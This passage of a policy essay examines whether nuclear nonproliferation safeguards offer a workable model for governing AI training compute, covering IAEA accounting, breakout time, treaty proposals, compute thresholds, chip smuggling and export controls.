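So a small programme can support a good deal of research scrutinising AI models, at least those whose weights are public. To study the others, researchers need the company's permission more than they need chips. OpenAI offered NAIRR's pilot up to $1 million in credits for using its models in research on safety and related subjects. That was useful, but outside examiners shouldn't have to depend on gifts from the company they examine. A law giving qualified researchers access to the most capable models would probably improve scrutiny more than another thousand GPUs would.

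Public compute also doesn't go to safety research unless someone allocates it for that purpose. Sarvam's model may be very useful to people who speak Indian languages, but building it wasn't a safety project. Sastry and colleagues want governments to favour technologies that reduce risk, such as defences against cyberattacks, and to supervise subsidised projects, because badly supervised public funding has paid for dangerous research in other fields. One simple method would be to reserve some of the computing hours for safety research. A tenth of India's chips would provide about 33 million GPU-hours a year, enough to train Apertus five times.

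## Compute as fissile material: the argument for nonproliferation

Public computers and subsidised chips spread compute to more people. The comparison with fissile material supports the opposite policy, in which governments keep large amounts of compute away from anybody who might train a dangerous model with it. The argument has three premises:

1. Nobody can build a nuclear bomb without enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and possible to track.
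2. By controlling these materials, governments have kept the number of countries with bombs small.
3. The most dangerous AI models also need an input that is hard to make and possible to track, namely a great deal of compute.

Therefore governments should control large amounts of compute much as they control fissile material.

Some evidence supports the second premise. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. Alliances and the expense of a bomb explain part of this, but Sastry and colleagues think the controls probably helped too.

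### How inspectors keep track of uranium

Natural uranium is about 0.71% uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which can't. According to WNTI, which represents companies that transport nuclear materials, fuel for the most common type of reactor starts at about 5% uranium-235. Bombs typically use about 90%. Enrichment plants raise the percentage with centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so fast that the slightly lighter uranium-235 separates out.

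The rules on uranium are light at the mine and get stricter as it gets closer to a form that would work in a bomb. Britain's agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), published by the UK government (2018), covers the location and yearly output of certain mines but doesn't require detailed accounts.

Further along, a country has to declare what nuclear material it holds and where. IAEA inspectors count fuel rods and containers, measure them, and compare the results with the country's records, as Nuclear Engineering International explains. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. The calculation is the same as in a shop's stocktaking:

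missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

If a plutonium store starts the year with 500 kg, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg, it should end it with 520 kg. If inspectors find 512 kg, 8 kg is missing.

The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" of plutonium as 8 kg, roughly the amount from which someone might make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. For highly enriched uranium, meaning uranium enriched to 20% or more, the significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235. The agency also sets a detection time, the longest it should take to notice that material is missing. The goal is one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that hasn't been in a reactor. An advisory group proposed the original numbers in 1977. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* points out that the group called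 them provisional guidelines, but they went into the agency's official glossary and inspectors still plan around them.

Inspectors can't stop a government from taking its own uranium. They can only raise the alarm, so other governments need to know how long they would have to respond. *Breakout time* is the minimum time a country needs to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. At 90% enrichment, a significant quantity is about 27.8 kg of metal. If the plant leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in its waste, making that much takes

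27.8 × (90 − 0.3) ÷ (0.71 − 0.3) ≈ 6,100 kg

of natural uranium. It also takes about 5,400 units of separative work, the standard measure of enrichment effort. A plant with 5,000 centrifuges, each doing one unit a year, would need about 13 months. If it started from reactor fuel, it would need less than four, because about 70% of the work has already gone into the fuel. Natural uranium has 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235, and by the time it is reactor fuel only 19 of those 140 are left to remove. For this reason, the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran limited both the country's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium, with the aim of keeping breakout time to at least a year.

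Nuclear inspections don't apply equally to all countries. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, most members agreed not to have nuclear weapons and accepted inspection of all their nuclear material in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China kept their weapons and choose which facilities to open to inspectors. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that India, Israel and Pakistan have separate agreements covering only particular items.

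### From ore to a capable model

In an appendix, Sastry and colleagues compare enriching uranium with training AI models. Miners dig up uranium ore and turn it into a powder called yellowcake, while factories turn raw materials into chips. Enrichment then turns yellowcake into low-enriched or highly enriched uranium, while training uses chips to produce a model below or above some level of capability. Each step is slow and expensive, and outsiders could monitor it.

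In a footnote, they correct their own comparison. Chips process data during training and are not themselves processed, so a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, and a data centre is more like an enrichment plant.

| Nuclear | AI, in the main comparison | AI, after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Yellowcake | Chips | Data |
| A centrifuge | No counterpart | A chip |
| An enrichment plant | A data centre | A data centre |
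| Enrichment | Training | Training |
| Low-enriched uranium | A less capable model | A less capable model |
| Highly enriched uranium | A more capable model | A more capable model |

Although the correction appears in a footnote, it is important because counting inventory can reveal diverted uranium but not misused centrifuges. Diverting uranium leaves less of it in the stock, whereas a centrifuge or chip can be used for forbidden work and still be in place when an inspector counts it. Inspectors therefore need to know how chips have been used as well as where they are. In an enrichment plant, they can swab surfaces for particles of highly enriched uranium, but ordinary chips keep no comparable record of the models they have trained.

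Data and model weights, which replace uranium in the corrected version, are even worse suited to stocktaking because copying them doesn't reduce the stock. An inspector can usefully count only the chips and the buildings that house them in the right-hand column.

Breakout time carries over better. The chips that trained Apertus managed about 1.12 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour each. At that rate, a government that secretly used 100,000 similar chips for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would finish in

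10²⁶ ÷ (1.12 × 10¹⁸ × 100,000) ≈ 890 hours

or about 37 days. An inspectorate that took a month to notice, which is the IAEA's goal for plutonium, would have a week left to do something about it. With 10,000 chips the run would take a year. As with Iran's centrifuges, the size of the plant determines how much warning everyone else gets.

### Four features of compute

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms because it is detectable, excludable, quantifiable and made by few suppliers.

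Large compute clusters are detectable by their power use and size. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and the building that houses a large cluster can cover several football fields. But a satellite photograph doesn't show what the chips are being used for, and many data centres run AI alongside other software. Chips also aren't radioactive, so the radiation scanners that detect uranium at ports won't find them.

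Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can disconnect an unwanted user, including a hacker. Sastry and colleagues contrast this with the American government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict RSA, an encryption method that anyone could use after reading about it.

Compute is easier to quantify than plutonium. Chips come in whole numbers and have published speeds, while plutonium often passes through plants as a liquid. If a plant handles 8 tonnes a year and measures it to within 1%, its total could be off by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, even if no one has stolen any.

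Nuclear items and advanced chips both come from few suppliers. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member countries coordinate their nuclear exports, keeps a list of items, and each one that also has ordinary uses is made by between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company.

These features apply to AI chips in large clusters, not to computers in general. Sastry and colleagues estimate that about one in 400,000 chips made in 2022 was a data-centre AI chip. They want the rules to exempt consumer devices and small clusters, partly to protect privacy. They would use compute controls only against harms too large for any company to pay for afterwards.

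### An atomic energy agency for AI

In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI called for "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposes that an international authority oversee any project above a certain threshold of capability or compute. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers meet safety standards and restrict how widely they deploy their models. Tracking compute and electricity would help it find these projects. Companies could start following such rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then make them law. Developers below the threshold would not need a licence.

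The authority OpenAI proposes would be much more powerful than the IAEA, which checks declarations and reports violations but leaves national regulators to license reactors and decide who may run them. The proposal combines an international inspectorate with something like the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and it is far harder to get governments to accept the licensing role.

A body that copied the IAEA closely would also inspect the wrong countries. The NPT puts its strictest inspections on countries without nuclear weapons, because its purpose is to stop more countries from getting them. The largest AI training runs take place in the United States and China, two of the five countries that choose which of their nuclear facilities to open to inspectors. An AI agency on the same terms could inspect every data centre in Brazil and Belgium, but only the American ones that the United States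 offered. The treaties under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites are a better model for limiting the leading AI powers.

### Checking what the chips have done

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a language model, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to inspect how AI chips are used. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights in its memory, a short code that changes completely if the weights change. Developers would keep a transcript of every large training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would pick chips at random and ask the developer which run each fingerprint came from. They would then repeat short stretches of that run to check that the training recorded in the transcript produces those weights.

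Inspectors wouldn't need to check many chips. Suppose 5% of a country's chips took part in a secret run. If inspectors examine 60 chosen at random, the chance that they find at least one is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

whether the country has ten thousand chips or ten million. Finding a run that used only 0.5% of them would take about 600. The calculation assumes that every chip is on the inspectors' list, so Shavit's scheme also needs governments to track chips from the factory onwards. It adds to a chip register the record of use that a register alone can't provide.

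Mauricio Baker studied inspections under three kinds of nuclear agreement in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). As Hatz summarises, Baker thinks checking an AI treaty could become no harder than what nuclear inspectors have handled before, provided that inspectors concentrate on chips and governments prepare in advance. Governments could develop ways of checking chips that don't expose companies' secrets, and could set up an incomplete inspection system early, with legal powers that they can extend quickly. The IAEA developed in roughly this way. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside the facilities they had been visiting, and governments agreed on wider inspection powers in 1997.

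Baker's conclusion depends on preparations that governments have mostly not made. Martin and Kelly (2026) similarly claimed in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders could verify and audit limits on how companies develop the most advanced models.

### Chips for Peace and compute security

Countries need a reason to accept inspections. In 1953 President Eisenhower offered to share peaceful nuclear technology under international supervision, a policy called Atoms for Peace. The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) adapts this bargain to AI. Member countries would regulate their own most advanced AI developers, share the benefits of AI widely, and together restrict nonmembers' access to chips and other essential inputs. A country that wanted chips would have a reason to join and follow the safety rules.

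Atoms for Peace is an awkward precedent for sharing the benefits of AI. Canada gave India a research reactor for peaceful use, the United States supplied heavy water for it, and India used plutonium from the reactor in its 1974 nuclear explosion. Exporters responded by setting up the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Sharing AI's benefits could be safer if members shared access to finished models over the internet, since the supplier could cut off a country that broke the rules. Countries that received chips would be harder to disarm. Hatz also reports the complaint that clubs of advanced countries deepen global inequality. Critics have long said the same about the nuclear rules.

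*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, has narrower aims. Its section on nonproliferation proposes keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and rogue states, and doesn't ask the great powers to limit themselves. Under what the paper calls compute security, governments would know where every high-end AI chip is. Sellers would need licences and have to report resales, and inspectors would visit to check that the chips were still in place. The chips could also confirm their location and stop working if moved without permission.

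The great powers have a common interest in such a scheme, because neither Washington nor Beijing wants terrorists to have a model that can design a virus. They had a similar interest in the NPT. But the scheme leaves the biggest developers free to train what they like, so it does not address the risk of an accident at one of them.

### Treaties that cap training

Other proposals would apply to everyone. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) describe a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would let governments stop any training run above an agreed number of FLOP. Controls inside the chips would limit the number of operations, require a renewable licence, and let chips connect only to a fixed set of others, so that nobody could assemble small clusters into a big one. Controls outside the chips would include a global register,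 checks on buyers and production quotas. Al Ramiah and colleagues borrow from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, and acknowledge that many of the hardware changes aren't ready.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and puts those above 10²² under supervision. Apertus used nearly seven times the maximum. Countries would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which fit in two ordinary servers. That sounds absurdly strict until one works out the breakout time. At the speed of the Apertus chips, a hidden cluster of 16 would need

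10²⁴ ÷ (1.12 × 10¹⁸ × 16) ≈ 56,000 hours

or more than six years, to reach the banned level. Someone could still connect many small clusters in secret, but a single unregistered one wouldn't be much of a threat to the cap.

A low cap gives inspectors more time but brings many more people under inspection. This tradeoff is milder under the nuclear rules, because few universities need 25 kg of highly enriched uranium.

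### Civil and military uses

In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) accept that bombs and advanced models both need scarce physical inputs, but they think the likeness mostly ends there. A country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, and the United States has agreements with nearly 50 countries that rely on this difference. AI models have no such dividing line, because the same system that helps a chemist find a drug could help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

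The line between civilian and military nuclear material is less sharp than this suggests. The same centrifuges make reactor fuel and bomb fuel, and a country with a large stock of reactor fuel has already done most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb. France extracts plutonium from spent fuel for use in its power stations. Governments chose 20% enrichment as a boundary because they needed one, not because uranium suddenly changes at that point, and they could choose a boundary for training compute in the same way.

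But a cap on compute would sacrifice much more than a limit on uranium enrichment. Hardly anybody outside navies and some research reactors needs uranium enriched to 90%, so banning it barely affects the electricity industry. The most capable AI models are also among the most useful, and a cap that prevents a dangerous one may also delay new medicines. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that enriched uranium has a narrower range of uses. A cap is still possible without a clear line between civil and military AI, but anyone proposing one has to show that the danger justifies giving up the benefits. The nuclear treaties are of little help with that, because they involved giving up much less.

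### All or nothing

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) makes a different objection, that a country either has the bomb or doesn't, whereas AI improves by degrees. Even an old, crude bomb changes how a country's neighbours treat it, but a slightly better AI model gives the country only a slightly better economy or army, as a slightly better engine would. The article concedes that superintelligence might be different if it gave its first owner a lasting advantage, but considers the idea ambiguous and unproven. It favours improving the bodies that already regulate medicines, aviation and telecommunications.

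The value of compute rises gradually with the amount, which does cause trouble for a treaty. A country that secretly makes half a bomb's worth of plutonium has gained very little, so inspectors can concentrate on the significant quantity. Exceeding a compute cap by half, however, may give a country a somewhat better model, which makes small violations tempting. The limit would also be hard to agree on. Physics determines how much plutonium a bomb needs, but there is no particular number of FLOP at which a model becomes dangerous, so some countries would say any limit was too low.

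The objection is weaker against controls meant to prevent catastrophic misuse. Whether a model can guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus is closer to a yes-or-no question than how well it writes contracts, even if its skill at biology improved gradually. Graded value can also be a reason to delay a rival, since staying a year ahead is worth something even if the rival eventually catches up. This supports export controls in a competition between countries, but it doesn't show that a worldwide treaty would work.

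*Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's security centre CISAC, also rejects the comparison with sudden disaster. It argues that harm from AI is more like nuclear winter, the cold and famine that could follow a nuclear war, than like the explosions. It warns that all-or-nothing thinking about AI could repeat some of the most dangerous habits of the nuclear arms race.

*AI Frontiers* also says that AI has no input as easy to restrict as fissile material, because smugglers move chips, software gets more efficient and China will learn to make its own chips. The article attributes nuclear control partly to scarce, geographically concentrated raw materials, but more than a dozen countries mine uranium. Enriched uranium is scarce because few countries have enrichment plants and suppliers restrict the equipment. Even so, the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands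 in the 1970s, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Nuclear controls delayed these countries but did not shut them out completely, and *AI Frontiers* accepts that export controls on chips can also cause delays.

### Agreement without a Hiroshima

Finally, Klyman and Piliero note that nuclear governance followed the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Governments already knew what they were trying to prevent, whereas they still disagree about how dangerous AI is.

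Hiroshima didn't produce agreement quickly, however. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control all dangerous nuclear activity, but the Soviet Union rejected it. The IAEA opened in 1957. By the time the NPT followed in 1968, after the Cuban missile crisis, five countries had the bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the NPT became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw that they would each gain from stopping newcomers. On that account, a disaster leads to a treaty only if the main rivals also expect to benefit from it.

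The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a mild test of what a shock can do. Two months later, AI dominated the opening week of the UN General Assembly. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which 22 leaders signed, asks UN members to explore a new international institution that would set standards, make verification possible and bring countries together when models cross "capability thresholds". These are some of the functions OpenAI wanted in 2023, but the call doesn't mention chips or any limit on training. Neither the American nor the Chinese leader signed it.

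That same week, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026). Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI, wants each country to act now by licensing developers and banning the most dangerous work. In November, governments and AI companies pledged in Paris to test the most powerful models and share warnings about serious incidents, according to Teige's *Finland's AI Safety Push* (2026).

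An incident that killed nobody was enough to get dozens of leaders talking about verification, but it hasn't produced an inspectorate. Klyman and Piliero estimated in 2024 that the United States and China controlled more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. An agency without them might write good standards, but it would have no right to enter most of the data centres that matter. Klyman and Piliero would start instead with promises about behaviour, such as notifying other countries of large training runs. They also suggest that rivals share safety technology, as the United States did when it told the Soviet Union about the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

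### What the nuclear comparison is still good for

These objections apply mainly to copying institutions from nuclear history. Hatz found that the 43 works also use that history as a source of concepts, warnings and bolder ideas, and these uses depend much less on how similar the two cases are.

Breakout time is a good example. The concept applies to any project that takes a known amount of work and a known number of machines, and it shows why a treaty might limit the size of clusters. Nuclear history also gives reasons not to rely on secrecy for safety. Toby Ord, one of the writers Hatz reviews, examined how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the first atomic bombs. He concluded that an AI developer shouldn't postpone its safety work until just before it builds a powerful system, because even with wartime security its ideas would leak and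 rivals would stay close behind.

Some researchers make the bolder argument that the most advanced AI should be under international control. They cite the American proposals of 1946 for controlling atomic energy, though the failure of one of these, the Baruch Plan, makes it harder to be optimistic.

The same history can encourage a race. The political scientist Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks the nuclear analogy has prevailed over all the others, and gives examples that have nothing to do with restraint. In 2024 a commission advising Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI first, and the following year the American energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons finds the analogy useful for thinking about decisions made by one person, which nonproliferation plans rarely mention. An American president can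 order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can also decide alone to release a model that others might use to harm millions. Several nuclear powers require more than one person to approve a launch, and a similar rule for releasing AI models wouldn't depend on tracking chips.

Hatz's review included only works that set out to draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and writers who thought the comparison useless had little reason to write such a work. The review is therefore evidence of how people use the comparison, but not of how often it leads them to good policy.

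Hatz's defence justifies using the comparison as a source of ideas, but it doesn't justify the argument that compute controls will work because uranium controls did. That argument depends on compute being enough like uranium that Shavit's inspectors can find the chips and a cap on FLOP limits what models can do. Hatz acknowledges that even warnings drawn from the comparison depend on some likeness between the two cases. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from the Baruch Plan that rivals won't accept an AI treaty that locks in one country's lead. Because the United States and its allies control the supply of the best chips, this is a good reason to worry about Chips for Peace, but only if China sees a chip club as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan.

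## Chip controls and compute thresholds tested against nuclear safeguards

A cap on training compute resembles the IAEA's significant quantity only if a dangerous ability continues to need about the same amount of compute. The amount of plutonium in a bomb has been fairly stable. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 contained about 6 kg, and the IAEA still plans its inspections around a significant quantity of 8 kg. Skilled designers can manage with less, but no design will start a chain reaction in a few grams. The compute needed for a given AI ability, by contrast, falls every year as developers find better training methods and data.

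### How long a threshold lasts

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's 2025 law on the largest developers uses the same threshold.

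Suppose a model needs 10²⁶ FLOP today to reach some dangerous level of skill, and the requirement falls to a third each year. Three years later it is

10²⁶ ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

which is below the EU's line and only a little more than half of what Apertus took. A model that all three rules would have covered could then escape them without anybody hiding anything.

For some time, the usual estimate was that algorithmic efficiency improved about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes an Epoch AI finding that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain a year, and a guess of fourfold by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also arrives at about threefold, but from the price of running models rather than the compute used to train them.

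Newer estimates vary more widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects published figures whose error bars run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its own best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates only 1.6-fold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which drafted the treaty with a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, suggests the figure might be 60-fold in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

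| Yearly gain | Whose estimate | What now takes 10²⁶ FLOP, three years later | Time until it takes less than 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Gundlach | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | Nearly 5 years |
| 3-fold | Several earlier studies | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | About 2 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 10²³ | 1 year |
| 60-fold | MIRI | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 7 months |

These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Gundlach holds the data and the model size fixed, so his figure leaves out improvements in data. Epoch AI's figure includes them, along with the extra training that follows the main run. For MIRI's estimate, the author identified models that reached a given score with less compute than any before them and fitted a line through those records at each score. The author then averaged the slopes, using weights chosen by judgement. Objections to this estimate on the forum LessWrong include that developers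 tune recent models to the tests and that some models may have seen the questions in training. But threefold was also criticised there as too low.

The Epoch AI author acknowledges a weakness in his earlier work, which assumed that every company has equally good methods at any given time. A critic, Parker Whitfill, showed that growth could be as much as nine times slower without this assumption.

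*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) raises a different doubt by suggesting that many of the gains appear only in large training runs. Its experiments compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. According to Epoch AI's account, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. These are tiny runs, so applying the result to modern models means extrapolating across several orders of magnitude. If the pattern holds, it would help inspectors, because someone with a small hidden cluster would benefit least from the new methods.

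Better data, some of it generated by other models, may explain much of the rest. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of its teacher model's performance with 3% of the compute. Catching up can therefore take far less compute than getting there first. Enriching uranium doesn't get easier in this way when a neighbouring country has already done it.

Meanwhile, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the largest training runs are growing about fivefold a year and have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. More and more models therefore cross the EU's threshold. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites a proposal to raise it to 10²⁶, but falling compute requirements are a reason to lower it.

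Raising the compute threshold and lowering it both make sense, because people want it to serve two purposes. A threshold meant to cover only the few most advanced models has to rise as those models use more compute, while one meant to catch any model that could help someone make a biological weapon has to fall. The significant quantity used in nuclear safeguards never had this problem, because eight kilograms of plutonium is equally dangerous however long a country has been producing it.

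The European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold, and it can also designate a model below the threshold if it considers the model equally capable. That makes the threshold a first filter, which is probably the best use for it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) accepts that thresholds are imperfect in general, since most risks vary continuously rather than jumping at a cutoff. IAEA inspectors weigh plutonium, but as Ansari points out, the existing compute rules rely on developers to report their own compute, with no independent technical check.

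A worldwide compute cap would be harder to maintain than a reporting rule. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that governments would have to keep lowering the cap, and that restraining AI for more than a few months would probably also mean restricting research that makes training more efficient. Nuclear treaties never had to restrict what physicists published to keep the 8 kg plutonium threshold meaningful.

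### Compute spent after training

The existing threshold rules also attach no duty to inference, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). A model often does better if it reasons for longer, or makes many attempts and keeps the best, though extra attempts help most when somebody can tell which one succeeded. As an illustration rather than a measurement, the paper suggests that an ability needing 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might need only 10²⁴ in one that uses a lot of inference.

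Heavy inference is cheap for one person and expensive for a business. Suppose a model the size of Apertus makes 1,000 attempts at a problem and writes 10,000 tokens each time. At two operations per weight for each token, that takes

2 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1,000 × 10,000) = 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

or about an hour on one modern chip. Doing the same once for each of 100 million customers would take 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than the whole training threshold. So a model may seem safe in the form a company can afford to sell, and be more capable in the hands of someone who cares about a single answer.

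Barnett adds that if a dangerous ability takes a very large amount of inference, only big clusters can supply it, and those are the easiest to monitor. An hour on one chip is far too little for an inspector to notice.

### Turning FLOP into chips

Customs officers can't seize a FLOP, so a threshold has to be converted into hardware before anybody can enforce it at a border. An H100 can in theory do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, and a well-run project gets about 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴. There are 7.78 million seconds in 90 days, so a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in that time needs

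10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.78 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000 chips

The EU's threshold corresponds to about 3,200 chips. After three years of threefold annual gains, the ability that now needs 32,000 chips would need about 1,200. After three years of tenfold gains, it would need 32, which fit in four ordinary servers. At sixtyfold, a single chip could do the job in two weeks. That seems implausible, which is a reason to treat MIRI's figure as describing a recent burst rather than as a forecast.

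In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview about new research at CSET, Tavenner (2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. At 32,000 chips per run, that is enough for 14 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. If 14 significant quantities of plutonium had been smuggled, nuclear safeguards would have failed badly.

The division overstates what the smuggled chips could do, however. They were of mixed types, and an A100, an older model, does less than a third of the work of an H100. They were also scattered. Journalists found sellers in China handling dozens of chips a month and buyers ordering 200 or 300 at a time. Thousands of chips spread across different companies' server rooms can run trained models for customers, but training a very large model normally requires fast connections between chips in one place.

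Still, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists cases from indictments and news reports that together involve about 157,000 chips. Two alleged schemes account for some 130,000 of them, and either would have been enough for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP if all its chips had reached one buyer. In the larger case, prosecutors describe a network of brokers, so the chips may well have gone to many buyers.

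Epoch AI made two separate estimates of the total. One starts from chips that left legitimate supply chains and allows for undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China by how much each one sells. The combined estimate is about 466,000 chips, equivalent in computing power to 660,000 H100s because many were newer and faster. That would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

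The number of smuggled chips could plausibly be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI's middle estimate is 25%, but the share could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. Nobody can account for chips the way the IAEA accounts for plutonium, because there is no closing inventory to count after the chips are sold.

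Chip smuggling also differs from uranium diversion because the receiving country hasn't agreed to the rules being broken. Under the NPT, a country that receives nuclear material has promised to account for it. China has made no such promise about American chips, and Epoch AI notes that selling them inside China is legal. The American controls are therefore closer to the nuclear suppliers' export rules than to safeguards, and they have to work without the receiving country's help.

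### Chips for rent

A Chinese company can use American chips without importing them. Until recently, it could generally rent them in a Malaysian or Singaporean data centre without breaking any rule. In May 2026, BIS told exporters that they needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company wherever it was located, but this didn't cover chips owned by someone else.

The rule of November 2026 covers many of those chips. BIS presented it as bringing the treatment of remote access into line with existing limits on physical shipments. Its text, which Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes, is more specific about the purpose, which is to hinder companies in "countries of concern" from using American chips "to train advanced SI models". (SI, for "super intelligence", is the administration's term for AI.)

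The licence requirement starts at about 760 H100s. At the speed used above, that many chips could do

760 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year

or just under the EU's threshold. Reaching 10²⁶ would take more than ten years. By today's standards this is a tight limit. But it is a fixed number like the others, and a single year of tenfold gains would let the same 760 chips do what takes 7,600 now.

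Morrison Foerster explains that the rule counts linked data centres as one and continues to apply after the sale, so an operator that later takes on a large Chinese customer may also need a licence. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get one. This is a sensible approach, comparable to a nuclear rule that limits how many centrifuges somebody may use, whoever owns them.

American policy has also loosened. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse licences to sell Nvidia's H200, a more powerful relative of the H100, to China. Officials now decide case by case. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, conclude that these sales help Chinese companies make up for their lack of compute in the short term but do not weaken China's determination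 to build its own chips. Nuclear suppliers would probably not tighten the rules on rented centrifuges while selling better ones to the same customer.

### Finding a chip by the speed of light

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require companies to verify where exported AI chips are. The CSET researchers Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen assessed whether methods of doing this were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise summarised the results for Tavenner in October 2026. Only visits by inspectors and a method based on "pings" met all four criteria. Video inspections, chips sent in by post, companies' own inventory software and satellite positioning each failed at least one, usually security.

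A ping is a short message that a trusted server sends to the chip, which replies. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the ping was sent, the two messages have travelled at most 2,000 km in total, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. A slow connection can make a chip seem further away than it is, but no connection can carry a signal faster than light.

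The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different costs and amounts of smuggling, and visits never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. They still describe serious limitations, and would use visits to follow up suspicious results. Feldgoise considers it impossible to stop smuggling completely, so the realistic aim is to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* calls BIS's resources extremely constrained, so better leads could help the agency a lot.

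A chip's location doesn't show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. This is a strong objection to relying on location checks alone, but it is weaker now that a separate rule covers rented chips. Location checks and the rental rule deal with different problems, as IAEA seals and particle swabs do.

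Another bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Commerce Department regulate remote use of chips directly instead of through their sale. The House passed it 369 to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. In early December 2026, Congress was also considering stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill, The Washington Sun reported.

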